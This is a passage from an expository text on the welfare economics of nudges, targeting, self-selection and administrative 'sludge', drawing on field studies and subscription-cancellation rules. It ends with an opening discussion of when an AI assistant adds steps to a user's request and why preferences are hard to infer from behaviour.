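Suppose a generous health plan has 100 members. Half are healthy and cost the insurer $2,000 a year each, and half are sick and cost $6,000 each, so the plan charges everyone $4,000. Coverage is worth $2,500 a year to each healthy member, which is more than it costs to cover them but less than they pay. They would be better off leaving, and only inertia keeps them in the plan.

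Now a reminder gets all the healthy members to leave. Each of them gains $1,500, but the premium rises to $6,000, and each sick member who stays loses $2,000. Together, the 100 people are $25,000 worse off, because the healthy members gave up coverage that was worth more to them than it cost to provide. The sick members bear the loss even though they chose well throughout and may have ignored the reminder.

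Handel found a similar pattern at a large American firm. The firm changed its health plans and made all employees choose again, but in later years it kept people in their old plans unless they switched. By comparing these choices, Handel estimated that employees acted as if switching cost them about $2,000 on average. A simulated policy that reduced this inertia improved individual choices when premiums were held fixed. But once premiums adjusted, the policy doubled the existing welfare loss from healthy and sick people choosing different coverage.

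The result depends on how the employer sets premiums. If it charged every employee the same extra amount for the generous plan, regardless of who enrolled, better choices would not raise the premium in this way. Handel's estimates also come from a single firm, so they show that such harm is possible but not how common it is.

### Inferring bias from the response to a nudge

Most studies of nudges don't measure anyone's bias. In *Judging Nudging*, List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2023) still try to estimate welfare effects from such studies, using 304 published estimates of how people respond to nudges and prices. In their main model, they assume a nudge removes at least part of each person's bias, so a change in behavior is evidence that the person had been making a mistake.

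They conclude that nudges increase welfare in all three markets they study, often by a lot. The table shows their estimates of the yearly gain per person, or per household for energy.

| Market | Nudge | Best tax or subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | $127 | $97 |
| Flu vaccination | $29 | $65 |
| Household energy | $108 | $974 |

In their model, nudges are better than taxes if people's biases vary a lot compared with the average harm or benefit to others. A nudge that works as they assume can correct different people by different amounts, which a tax can't do. Smokers' biases vary widely, which favors nudges. Electricity use does so much damage to the climate that differences in bias hardly matter, which favors a tax. For vaccines, the figures are imprecise, so nudges and subsidies might be equally good.

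The main disagreement with Allcott and colleagues is about whether the people who respond most to a nudge were the most mistaken. In the two-group example, only the careful buyers responded to the label. A researcher who assumed that nudges reduce bias would conclude that they had been overvaluing the drink and would count their new mistake as a gain. Allcott and colleagues report that this assumption does not fit their data, since the labels' effects were not closely related to bias.

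They also question how List and colleagues use the published estimates, which are averages from different nudges in different places. The spread of those averages is a poor measure of how much people differ in their response to any one nudge. Ten studies could all find that a label reduces demand by 5 percent, even if each label affected some people strongly and others not at all.

List and colleagues also tried other assumptions. If nudges deceive people instead of correcting their mistakes, the case for taxes is even stronger, but the preferred policy in each market stays the same. If nudges make people feel guilty, the preferred policy can change for cigarettes and vaccines but not for energy. Their preference for taxing energy over nudging people to save it is therefore fairly robust, but their estimate of how much good a nudge does is much less robust because it depends on the assumption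 that the nudge corrects mistakes.

To get better evidence, researchers would need to observe the same people with and without a nudge and measure their biases separately. For food labels, Allcott and colleagues suggest tracking shoppers' purchases before and after the labels appear and comparing the changes with the shoppers' answers to questions about nutrition and self-control. Even without fully estimating welfare, a study could report whether the nudge most affected the people who seemed most likely to be making a mistake.

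## Aiming nudges at the people predicted to need them

A regulator that could tell who was about to make a mistake could nudge only those people. Nobody can predict this perfectly, but even a fairly rough prediction can turn a policy that does net harm into one that does net good.

The cost-benefit test needs only a small change. Suppose a prediction flags a share s of mistaken choosers and also, wrongly, a share f of deliberate choosers. If only the flagged people get the nudge, the net benefit per person in the whole population is

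psB − (1 − p)fC,

less the cost of making the prediction. (Profits and other running costs are left out here.)

Suppose 30 of 100 people are about to make a mistake and the other 70 are choosing deliberately. A nudge would be worth $20 to each of the 30 and would cost each of the 70 $10. Nudging everyone produces $600 in gains and $700 in costs, a net loss of $1 per person. If the prediction selects 70% of the mistaken choosers (s = 0.7) and 20% of the deliberate ones (f = 0.2), the nudge reaches 21 people who gain $420 in total and 14 who lose $140. The net benefit is $2.80 per person across all 100, so the prediction is worth buying if it costs less than that per person.

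The table keeps the same prediction and varies C.

| C | Nudge everyone | Nudge only flagged people |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | +$5.65 | +$4.13 |
| $5 | +$2.50 | +$3.50 |
| $10 | −$1.00 | +$2.80 |

When C is 50 cents, targeting makes the policy worse. It spares 56 deliberate choosers a total of $28, but it misses nine mistaken choosers who would have gained $180. Even perfect prediction would add only 35 cents per person. With these figures, targeting is better than nudging everyone only if C is above about $3.20. Prediction therefore matters most for policies that are not already asymmetric, or for nudges that cost a lot to deliver.

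### People at risk may not respond

The formula assumes that flagged people who are mistaken will respond to the nudge and gain from it. But a model may predict who is likely to behave badly, who will respond, or who is biased, and these are often different people.

American students have to renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. Three students who probably won't renew might have different reasons. One has dropped out and doesn't plan to return, so she isn't making a mistake. Another wants the money but wrongly believes he no longer qualifies, and a reminder of the deadline won't correct that belief. The third wants the money but keeps forgetting to apply. A model that predicts who will fail to apply would flag all three, but a reminder would help only the third.

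*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyzes two trials of such reminders at community colleges in New York City. In the 2017 trial of about 25,000 students, texts and emails raised the share who applied by a June deadline from 37 to 43 percent. The paper also estimates what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only half the students.

Reminding a random half would have achieved half the gain. Reminding the half least likely to apply would have achieved less than a third of it, although those students seemed to need help most. The best rule, which gave priority to students with a middling chance of applying, achieved about 75 percent of the gain.

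That rule assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by the same factor. Suppose it raises the odds by 30 percent. A 5 percent chance of applying then becomes 6.4 percent, and a 95 percent chance becomes 96.1 percent. The gain is much larger for a student with a 50 percent chance, which rises to 56.5 percent.

Athey and colleagues found no sign that the reminders discouraged anyone from applying, and ignoring a text takes a few seconds, so C was probably close to zero. A college that can afford to remind everyone should do so, because reminding only half the students loses a quarter of the gain even with the best rule for choosing them. The estimates are more useful to a college that wants to try something else, such as a phone call, with students for whom texts don't work.

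Home energy reports show the opposite pattern, where the people with the most to change respond most. Knittel and Stolper (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, studied 15 waves of experiments covering about 900,000 customers of Eversource, a New England utility. The reports reduced electricity use by an average of 9 kilowatt-hours a month. Predicted reductions ranged from about 1 to 33 kilowatt-hours, and heavy users cut back most.

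Targeting is worthwhile here because each household's reports cost about $7 a year. Saving a kilowatt-hour is worth about 6.5 cents to society, so the average household's savings are worth $7.02 a year and barely cover the cost. If a household saves 33 kilowatt-hours a month, the savings are worth almost $26 a year, but if it saves only 1, they are worth less than a dollar. Knittel and Stolper also use Allcott and Kessler's results to add what households would probably pay for the reports.

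In simulations, sending reports only to households whose predicted benefit exceeded $7 produced three to five times the net benefit of the utility's actual program. A simple rule based on past electricity use did almost as well as the machine-learning model. A utility could therefore target its reports without detailed personal data, but a college that used a similar rule and wrote to the students with the worst prospects would do worse than if it chose students at random. Only a trial can show whether a simple rule works in a given setting.

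### People who respond may not be mistaken

Neither study measured bias, so a household that uses a lot of electricity may be careless or just large, and the households that responded most to the energy reports did contain more adults. Heavy users were also more likely to tell Allcott and Kessler that the reports made them feel guilty. Knittel and Stolper predict the reports' value to each household from characteristics such as income and marital status, not from energy use, so their estimates could miss a burden that falls mainly on the households they would target.

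For some nudges, targeting the people predicted to respond most strongly would reach the wrong people. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks had the least effect on people who said they definitely drank too much, so targeting based on predicted response would tend to direct the warnings to everyone else. In the example where inattentive buyers ignore a label and careful buyers overreact to it, a model trained to predict response would flag only the careful buyers, giving the worst possible result, s = 0 and f = 1.

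A planner could instead measure bias in a sample of people and predict it for others from their characteristics. *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (Porat and Strahilevitz 2014) proposes something similar for default rules. Some people would get plenty of information and time to choose the terms of a contract. Everyone else would get as a default the terms chosen by the most similar people in that group. A driver who never reads insurance forms might then get the policy that informed drivers like her prefer, rather than the one that suits the average driver in New Jersey.

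Basing each person's default on their own past choices would be cheaper, but it would repeat any mistakes in those choices. A worker who has saved too little for ten years would get a low savings rate by default. Sunstein sees a large role for personalized defaults, but he also notes that they don't give people practice in choosing for themselves.

A model that can find mistaken choosers is also useful to anyone who profits from mistakes. Suppose a tempting offer earns a seller $20 from each mistaken customer but annoys each deliberate customer enough to lose the seller $10 of later business. With the same p, s and f as before, sending the offer to everyone loses an average of $1 per customer, so the seller doesn't send it. Sending it only to flagged customers earns an average of $2.80 across all customers. The risk of losing deliberate customers' business had protected the mistaken ones,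 but the model lets the seller avoid sending the offer to most deliberate customers. A regulator that pays for research on predicting bias should consider who else will use the results.

### Letting people select themselves

People often know things about themselves that no data set contains. If the people who need help ask for it, a planner can target them without having to predict who they are. The sin license works this way, as do apps that people install to interrupt their own scrolling.

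Asking people what they need can fail when money is involved. Suppose a health program pays people to reach a daily step target of their choice. If every target pays the same, even people who walk a lot have a reason to pick the easiest. Dizon-Ross and Zucker (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy*, avoided this in a trial with 6,800 adults in urban India who had diabetes, high blood pressure or early signs of them. They paid more for harder targets, so people who already walked a lot tended to choose those.

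BFI's *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy* (2025), a brief from the University of Chicago, reports the results. People who only wore a pedometer walked 7,192 steps a day. Paying everyone to reach the same medium target raised this to 7,720, and letting people choose their own target raised it to 8,140. Choice increased the effect of the payments by about 80 percent, while average payments rose by a statistically insignificant 8 percent. Using extensive personal data to assign targets would have worked about as well, but people could have cheated by walking less while the program was measuring them.

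In *Choosing Who Chooses*, Ida, Ishihara and colleagues (2022) combined self-selection with prediction. In the summer of 2020, they randomly assigned 3,870 Japanese households to get a rebate, go without it, or decide for themselves. The rebate paid 100 yen, then about $1, for each kilowatt-hour saved on hot afternoons. About 37 percent of the households that could decide signed up, although signing up could not cost them any money.

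The researchers used the results to compare four ways of running the program.

| Who gets the rebate | Gain per household |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 121 yen |
| Anyone who signs up | 181 yen |
| Households chosen from data | 186 yen |
| Data decide who gets it, who doesn't and who may choose | 477 yen |

The last policy would give the rebate to 31 percent of households, withhold it from 24 percent and let the other 45 percent choose. Among the households that may choose, those that sign up produce an average gain of about 2,200 yen each, while enrolling the rest would lose about 740 yen each. Among the households that get the rebate automatically, even those that would not have signed up produce a gain of about 600 yen each, which would be lost if everybody had a choice.

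These gains are savings to the electricity system, minus the cost of running the program. A household that signed up and saved little counted as a loss even if it was happy with the money. Similarly, a good choice in the Indian trial was one that produced more steps for the same payment. Both trials show that self-selection can serve a planner's goal, but neither tested whether the people who come forward are the ones making mistakes.

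### When people misjudge their own bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive procrastinators would not sign up for help, because they expect to do the job tomorrow. Self-selection therefore misses some of the most biased people, because they don't believe they have a problem.

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested this by offering 1,248 people commitment contracts for going to the gym. These contracts penalize people who miss a goal they have set and pay nothing extra to those who reach it. Many people accepted, and they went to the gym more often. But whether people accepted had little to do with the gap between their plans and their actions, or with how large they thought that gap was.

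About half of the people who accepted a contract to go to the gym more often also accepted one to go less often. Since hardly anyone could need both, many of them may have misunderstood the offer or wanted to please the researchers. Information that made people more aware of their time inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts made people worse off overall, and that paying people a little for each visit would have produced the same increase in exercise more efficiently.

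A saver who partly foresees temptation can end up worse off than one who doesn't foresee it at all. Suppose skipping a weekly deposit will be worth $5 to him at the time, but he expects it to be worth only $2. He may agree to a $3 penalty for skipping, expecting that to stop him. He then skips anyway and loses the $3. A saver who expects no temptation may see no point in the contract and so avoid the penalty.

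Something like this may have happened in the field experiment in *When Commitment Fails*, which offered low-income people a savings account with a plan and a penalty that they chose themselves. The account greatly increased average savings, but 55 percent of clients broke their plans and lost money, possibly because they chose penalties too small to keep them to the plan.

Requiring everyone to answer yes or no, known as active choice, reaches people who would have wanted help but never got round to asking. That could describe many of the 63 percent of Japanese households that turned down free money. Active choice doesn't help people who answer no because they wrongly think they are fine, and it makes everyone who chooses deliberately answer a question.

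### Choosing which nudge each person gets

Prediction can also match different people with different nudges. Peer, Egelman and colleagues did this in *Nudge me right* (2020) with messages that encourage people to choose stronger passwords. In their first experiment, about 1,800 people role-played creating an email password and answered questions about how they make decisions. Different messages worked for different people. A meter showing the password's strength, for example, helped only people who gave relatively little thought to the future or who tended to rely on others when deciding.

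The second experiment, with 931 new participants, used these results to predict whether each person would respond better to the meter or to an estimate of how long a hacker would need to crack the password. Typical passwords from people who got the message predicted to suit them would take about four times as long to crack as those from people who got one of the two at random. Matching also did better than giving everyone the hacking estimate, even though that estimate was the more effective of the two messages on average.

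A stronger password isn't always better, because people may forget it. Almost two in five participants in the first experiment couldn't remember theirs a week later, and the second experiment didn't test memory. Peer and colleagues hesitate to recommend such nudges on every website and note that security experts prefer password managers, which create and store passwords automatically.

Language models make it possible to write a new message for each person instead of picking from a short list. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, tried this with 233 students in Beijing dormitories over five weeks. One group got weekly text reports on their electricity and hot water use, and a second got the reports as images. A third got the images plus suggestions that a language model wrote for each student from their profile, recent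 consumption and earlier comments. Each suggestion described an everyday situation in which to use it and roughly estimated the savings.

Students who received personal suggestions used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity per room per day than students who received the text report, a difference of about 18 percent of average use before the trial. The image alone made no clear difference. The effect on hot water was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.087). No group received generic tips, so the trial can't show whether the personal details mattered or whether any practical advice would have worked. It also didn't measure what students gave up to save electricity, or whether those who cut back had been using too much by their own standards.

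The model's instructions limited it to low-risk suggestions, and a researcher checked each one before it went out. A company using the same method to sell things would not have the same reason for restraint. Peer and colleagues warn that people on low incomes could be especially vulnerable to nudges designed to exploit them, because worrying about money takes up attention they need for careful decisions.

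Personalized messages also require personal data, and the Beijing profiles included psychological measures. If people dislike being profiled, profiling harms everyone whose data the planner uses, including people who never get a nudge. In the first example, targeting produced a net benefit of $2.80 per person, so it would do net harm if people's dislike of profiling were equivalent to losing an average of $3 each. Peer and colleagues suggest keeping information about people's traits on their own devices, which would reduce this harm. A menu like the one in the Indian trial avoids most of the harm.

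### Errors that fall on particular groups

A prediction can work well on average but badly for some groups. Suppose the population in the first example consists of two groups of equal size whose members make mistakes equally often, and the model was trained mostly on data from group 1.

| | s | f | Net benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | $5.05 |
| Group 2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | $0.55 |
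| Average | 0.7 | 0.2 | $2.80 |

The average is the same as before, but group 1 gets almost all of the benefit. A deliberate chooser in group 2 is seven times as likely to get a nudge she doesn't need. If group 2 is a minority that officials have often treated as irresponsible, the insult may harm her more than the nudge itself does. Removing group membership from the data may not help, because other facts, such as an address, can reveal it. A planner can find the problem only by measuring s and f separately for each group, which requires knowing who in each group was mistaken.

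Targeting treats people differently even when the predictions are accurate. In the Eversource experiments, the average home was worth about $356,000 among the fifth of households that responded most and $460,000 among the fifth that responded least. Targeting strong responders would therefore send more reports to people with cheaper homes. This is good if the reports save them money they would rather keep, but not if the reports mainly make them feel guilty. Knittel and Stolper suggest that a utility should also consider what to offer the households it leaves out.

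Giving everyone the same nudge has unequal effects too. Peer and colleagues describe a trial of letters that told taxpayers how many of their neighbors had paid. The letters worked on most people but backfired among the 5 percent with the largest debts. A tax office that knows this can send those people a different letter.

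## Sludge: what added friction costs people who know what they want

Adding friction (time, effort or steps between wanting something and getting it) is cruder than a targeted nudge because everyone faces it. It protects hasty people by getting them to stop, but people who carry on bear the full burden. Suppose the piano law required buyers to fill in a two-hour form instead of waiting three days. The man who came in from the rain would give up on the first page, losing five minutes but keeping his $3,000. The pianist would spend two hours completing the form.

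The economist Richard Thaler popularized the term "sludge" for harmful friction. In *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), he describes it as nudging for evil, which makes wise decisions harder. According to Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, he defines it by "friction and bad intentions". Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, doesn't require bad intentions and counts any excessive or unjustified friction. On either definition, sludge makes it harder for people to get what they want or are entitled to. Sunstein's is more useful for judging policy, since a badly written form wastes as much time as one made difficult on purpose.

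### How small burdens add up

If a million people each spend half an hour on a form, they spend 500,000 hours in total, worth $7.5 million at $15 an hour. Sunstein's *Sludge and Ordeals* (2018) reports that the US government imposed 9.78 billion hours of paperwork in 2015, or about 30 hours for every person in the country.

The larger cost often falls on people who never finish. If 5 percent of the million give up on a benefit worth $1,000, they lose $50 million. The government keeps that money, so it isn't all waste, but each of those people loses the whole benefit, however small the obstacle that stopped them. As with disclosures, losses build up from step to step. If only 3 percent of the people who reach each step drop out there, about a quarter of applicants will be gone after ten steps.

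Friction can do more than waste people's time. Having to prove that you are poor can be humiliating, and a payment that arrives three months late may come after the recipient has been evicted. Unlike a fee, friction also raises no money that a government could return to the public, a drawback it shares with guilt campaigns.

### The case for ordeals

Economists have nevertheless defended some friction as a way to direct help to the poor. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser made the best-known argument in 1982. They proposed that an "ordeal", such as a long queue, might screen out people who don't need a benefit, because their time is worth more than the time of people who do.

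Suppose a government has $400,000 for 1,000 poor people but can't distinguish them from 1,000 better-off people who would also claim. Without a queue, everyone claims and gets $200. Now suppose claimants must queue for 14 hours and each receives $400. The better-off people earn $30 an hour, so queuing would cost them $420 and they don't claim. The poor earn $8 an hour, so queuing costs them $112 and leaves them with $288. The queue wastes 14,000 hours, but each poor person is still $88 better off than without it.

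The argument depends on what kind of effort the ordeal requires. Deshpande and Li show in an appendix to *Who Is Screened Out?* that the same model gives the opposite result if the ordeal takes mental effort and people with low earning power find that effort harder. An accountant might complete in an hour a complicated form that someone who reads poorly can't complete at all. Behavioral economics offers a further reason to expect this, since Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir argue that poverty imposes a "bandwidth tax" that uses up the attention people need for tasks such as applying for benefits. We can only find out which effect is larger by looking at who drops out.

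### When disability offices closed

Deshpande and Li studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed 118 local offices. Staff at these offices help people apply for disability benefits but don't decide who is disabled enough to get them. The researchers compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas whose nearest office closed at least two years later.

Applications fell by 10 percent, but the number of people who ended up with benefits fell by 16 percent. The closures put off about 34 people who would have been approved for every 10 who would have been refused. People who would have been refused at first and approved on appeal dropped out most (34 percent), while the most severely disabled hardly dropped out (3 percent). Applications fell by 14 percent among people who hadn't finished high school and by 5 percent among college graduates.

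The added friction looks minor. The drive to the nearest open office took 10 minutes longer, the wait there 5 minutes longer, and the office's part of the paperwork about 3 days longer. Deshpande and Li attribute 54 percent of the fall in applications to crowding at the remaining offices and 4 percent to the extra distance. The applicants who gave up behaved as if their time were worth $100 an hour, although the average applicant had earned about $15,000 a year. Either the hassle was a much greater burden than the lost time alone, or they were not weighing it against the benefit.

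Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion. This estimate uses the government's standard for who deserves benefits. If only the most severely disabled people deserve them, the closures did more good than harm, because most of the people they kept from getting benefits were less severely disabled.

### When older people got help with food aid

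Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, tested the effect of reducing friction. They worked with about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who probably qualified for food aid but did not receive it. A third, chosen at random, got a letter from the state about their likely eligibility, with a number to call. Another third got nearly the same letter, but with the number of a nonprofit whose staff filled in callers' applications and helped them collect the documents. The rest got no letter.

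| Group | Enrolled within nine months | Average monthly benefit of those who enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | 6% | $146 |
| Letter | 11% | $115 |
| Letter and help | 18% | $101 |

Both letters raised enrollment, at a cost of about $20 per additional person enrolled without help and $60 with it. But the newcomers were healthier and less needy than the people who had enrolled by themselves. Average benefits fell, and food aid pays less to people with more income. The figures imply that someone who enrolled only because of a letter got roughly $80 a month. Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict this result, since the friction had been keeping out people who needed the benefit less.

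About 70 percent of the people who got a letter didn't respond, which complicates that conclusion because they were poorer and sicker than those who did. The letters removed friction only for people who open their mail and pick up the phone. The others may have faced obstacles that neither letter addressed.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Deshpande and Li mainly look at the share of applicants the government approves. By that measure the Pennsylvania letters did no harm, because about three-quarters of applications succeeded in every group. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo look at how needy the successful applicants are.

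The studies also covered different people. An office closure takes help away from people who relied on it, many of them with little education and complicated medical files, while a letter attracts people who can manage the process once they know about it. Both findings can therefore be true of the same program, with friction keeping out some people who need the benefit less and others who need it badly but can't cope with the paperwork.

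We can know who drops out without knowing whether friction is good for them. If people decide correctly whether to apply, those who narrowly decide against it lose almost nothing by staying away. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo doubt that they do. Applying takes about five hours, worth perhaps $75 to someone on a low income. Allowing for the chance of refusal, even a less needy applicant can expect about $430 over three years, and a needier one about $4,800. Someone who gives up an expected $4,800 to save $75 worth of time must feel enormous shame about claiming or think the chance of success is below 2 percent. Surveys suggest that many don't know they qualify.

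Friction that works this way reverses the asymmetry, because the mistake is giving up. It also protects applicants poorly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a quarter of applicants would be refused, and giving up early saves each of them $75. The others would each receive $576, the smallest food-aid benefit over three years, so giving up costs them $501 after allowing for the time they save. For applicants as a group to gain, the friction would have to stop ineligible people more than about 20 times as often as eligible ones, even if it cost nothing to those who persisted.

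A government that still wants the friction needs a non-paternalistic reason for it. Sunstein lists several, including preventing fraud, collecting useful information and reserving benefits for those who need them most, but finds most of them more attractive in principle than in practice. How much fraud prevention is worth depends partly on values. *Optimal Sludge?* (Sunstein and Gosset, 2020) reports a pilot survey in which an overwhelming majority would let some ineligible people receive benefits to ensure that eligible people did, unless the number of ineligible recipients was very high.

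### What expired cards reveal about subscriptions

Sellers can use friction by making a purchase easy to start and hard to stop, and by letting it continue until the customer does something. Most subscriptions renew automatically, which suits people who want them and also brings in money from people who have forgotten them.

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) measures the second group by using payment card replacements. When a bank replaces a card, the customer usually has to give the subscription service the new details, so for one month the subscription ends unless the customer acts. The researchers used a large card network's records to follow customers of ten popular American services, including entertainment, newspapers and home security. In the Reynolds Center's *The subscription trap and the cost of consumer inertia*, Klopack said people were about four times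 as likely to cancel in a replacement month as in a normal one. Harford (2023), in *Netflix and bill*, reports that an earlier version of the study found a rise from 2 percent to at least 8 percent.

The sharp rise shows that many subscribers stay only because staying takes no effort. Einav and colleagues couldn't tell from the data whether these subscribers weren't paying attention or found cancelling a nuisance, so they modeled each explanation in turn. In the first model, subscribers think about whether to renew in only 18 percent of months on average, so someone who stops wanting a service typically takes five or six months to notice. This inattention raises sellers' revenue by 87 percent on average, ranging from 14 percent to more than 200 percent depending on the service. In the second model, the nuisance of cancelling raises revenue by 120 percent.

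These estimates take the original subscribers as given. A field experiment at a European newspaper found that some people foresee that they will forget to cancel and so never sign up, which makes a seller's true gain from automatic renewal smaller than estimated. Some people who left in the month their card was replaced may not have wanted to, because entering a new card number is friction too. The second model allows for people who leave for this reason.

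Strulov-Shlain points out in *Discussion*, a comment on the study, that the right remedy depends on the cause. A cancel button helps someone who has been putting off a phone call but does nothing for someone who has forgotten the subscription exists. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the more important cause, though they call their evidence circumstantial. They calculate that making customers choose every six months whether to continue would remove a little under half of the extra revenue in either model.

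For a contented subscriber, that rule means two extra clicks a year. But if the service stops when she doesn't answer, she might discover only after a burglary that her home alarm is off. A reminder with a cancel button avoids that risk because the service continues if she ignores it, but for the same reason, some people who have forgotten their subscriptions will keep paying.

### Making it easier to leave

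In October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click to cancel" rule for offers in which a customer's silence counts as agreement to pay. According to Lerman Senter's *Click to Cancel Rule Vacated Ahead of July 14th Deadline*, the rule would have required sellers to describe their terms truthfully and clearly, get express consent to automatic renewal, and provide a simple way to cancel. A federal appeals court struck it down on July 8, 2025, days before sellers had to comply in full, because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's costs and benefits.

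The decision left older and narrower law in place. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) explains that the agency's surviving rule, from 1973, covers only arrangements like book-of-the-month clubs, and FTC staff estimated in 2024 that it applied to 25 sellers. A 2010 statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges, but only for online sales. About 30 states have their own laws, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026).

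The FTC used the 2010 statute against Amazon, alleging that the company had led people to join its Prime membership program without realizing it and had made cancelling complicated to stop them leaving. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, of which $1 billion was a penalty and $1.5 billion was for customers. The FTC quotes company documents in which employees called leading people into unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". Outsiders seldom see such evidence of bad intentions. Amazon maintains that it always followed the law (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). It also told Ho that the settlement only requires it to keep its existing sign-up and cancellation process (*Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*).

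The FTC began work on a new national rule in March 2026 but had not announced one by early October. New York City introduced its own on October 1. TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026) reports that businesses there must let customers cancel by the same method they used to sign up, with penalties that start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for repeated offenses. The city expects residents to save between $21.5 million and $162.5 million a year, a wide range that suggests how uncertain estimates of sludge's costs are.

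The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires businesses to make subscriptions easy to cancel and to send regular reminders that they are about to renew. If inattention is a larger problem than difficulty cancelling, the reminders could matter more.

Like the EU's withdrawal button, all these rules do well on the asymmetric test because satisfied customers can ignore them and sellers bear the cost. Much of that cost is lost revenue from people who no longer wanted the product.

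### Auditing sludge

Sunstein proposes that governments and firms conduct regular sludge audits, listing the burdens they impose, estimating the harm each one does and deciding which to remove. Suppose a city audits a $500 childcare grant. A thousand eligible parents start an application, and those who give up do so after finishing a step.

| Step | Minutes per person | Parents who give up | Cost of time at $15 an hour | Grants lost |
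|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create an account | 10 | 50 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Upload documents | 60 | 200 | $14,250 | $100,000 |
| Attend an interview | 90 | 100 | $16,875 | $50,000 |
| Return a signed letter | 15 | 50 | $2,438 | $25,000 |

The interview takes the most time, but the document requirement causes as many lost grants as the other three steps combined, so an audit that counts the parents who give up would start with the documents. The city should then check what each step achieves. If the interviews catch many false claims and the signed letters have never caught one, it can drop the letters at once and save eligible parents about $27,000. It might also ask whether another city department already has the documents.

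The hardest part is finding out about people who left without saying why. Deshpande and Li did this for the disability offices by linking closures to records of who applied, then estimated the net cost of closing each office in the country. The closures the government chose had a lower net cost than closing the average office, but a much higher one than the least harmful closures it could have chosen. With an estimate like this beforehand, the government could have saved the same rent with less harm to applicants.

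### Telling protection from sludge

A delay that keeps a panicked investor from selling everything can look identical on a screen to one that keeps a customer from cancelling a gym membership. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who gives up, whether they later regret giving up, and who gains when they do.

Answering the first question means comparing the people who stop with those who carry on. Protective friction should mostly stop people whose choice would have gone badly. If it mainly stops people with little education, unreliable internet or two jobs, it is filtering them by resources, and their choice may have been sound. The disability offices failed this test, as did laws requiring a second trip to an abortion clinic, which had their largest effects on women who lived far away.

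Regret is harder to observe. People who give up on a benefit may never learn what they missed, and people who stay in a gym may persuade themselves that they wanted to. What people do once the obstacle is gone is usually better evidence. In Pennsylvania, about 90 percent of the additional enrollment remained 23 months after the letters, so few of the people who got past the friction seem to have changed their minds, though inertia may account for some of this, as it does with subscriptions. In the subscription study, only about one in five customers who stopped paying for at least two months came back within the 25 months that the researchers followed them, which suggests that leaving was usually not a mistake.

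As for who gains, a gym that makes cancelling difficult keeps the membership fees, and a benefits office that deters applicants stays within its budget. Neither has much reason to find out whether it has added too much friction. A gain to the designer is a reason to demand better evidence on the other two questions, but it doesn't prove that the friction is sludge. A bank that holds a large transfer to a stranger for a day may avoid paying a refund and also protect its customer's savings from fraud.

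A regulator could get that evidence with a simple trial. Suppose a gym makes members cancel in person because it believes many who want to quit in January are glad in March that they didn't. The regulator has the gym offer online cancellation to a random half of its members. Of every 100 who try to leave, 60 succeed in person and 95 succeed online, so the in-person rule stops 35. If about 35 more per 100 have rejoined by March in the online group than in the other group, the gym was right about them. If only two or three more have, the rule mostly kept people paying for memberships they wanted to cancel.

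## When an AI assistant should act, ask, delay or decline

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that can send emails, move files and buy things for its user. Like a benefits office or a gym, it can add a step before giving people what they ask for. Unlike a legislature, it can choose that step separately for each request. But it often can't tell whether a request is a mistake, as the piano shop couldn't tell its two buyers apart.

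Suppose Maya tells her assistant to delete a folder called "Kitchen". There are at least four possibilities:

- She has made a slip and meant the folder called "Kitchen old".
- She is acting on an impulse, because she has just argued with her builder and wants every trace of the project gone.
- She has a settled wish. The kitchen is finished and she needs the space.
- The assistant has misread her. She has two folders with that name, and it has picked the wrong one.

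A question would probably resolve the first and last cases. But if Maya is acting on an impulse, she will say she is sure, and if her wish is settled, the question wastes her time.

### Why more data on behavior may not help

An assistant can't learn to tell these cases apart just by observing Maya, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that this is true even of an assistant that already predicts a person's every action.

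One model explains a person's behavior using a reward function, which describes how good each action is for the person, and a planner, which turns those goals into behavior, with whatever biases the person has. Suppose Leo chooses bingo in the evening but not in the morning. His behavior can't rule out any goal, because for every reward function there is some planner that would produce exactly that behavior, such as one that ignores the reward function and always does what Leo does.

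When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both Leo's goals and his planner, the process that turns those goals into actions. They argue that the simplest explanations include three absurd ones: that he wants whatever he happens to do and never errs, that he wants the opposite and always picks the worst action, and that he wants nothing. Each takes little more than a description of his behavior, which any explanation has to include. Most people would say that Leo would rather not play but gives in when he is tired. That explanation is longer because it also has to describe his bias. Reversing both his goals and his planner gives another explanation of about the same length, in which he wants the opposite.

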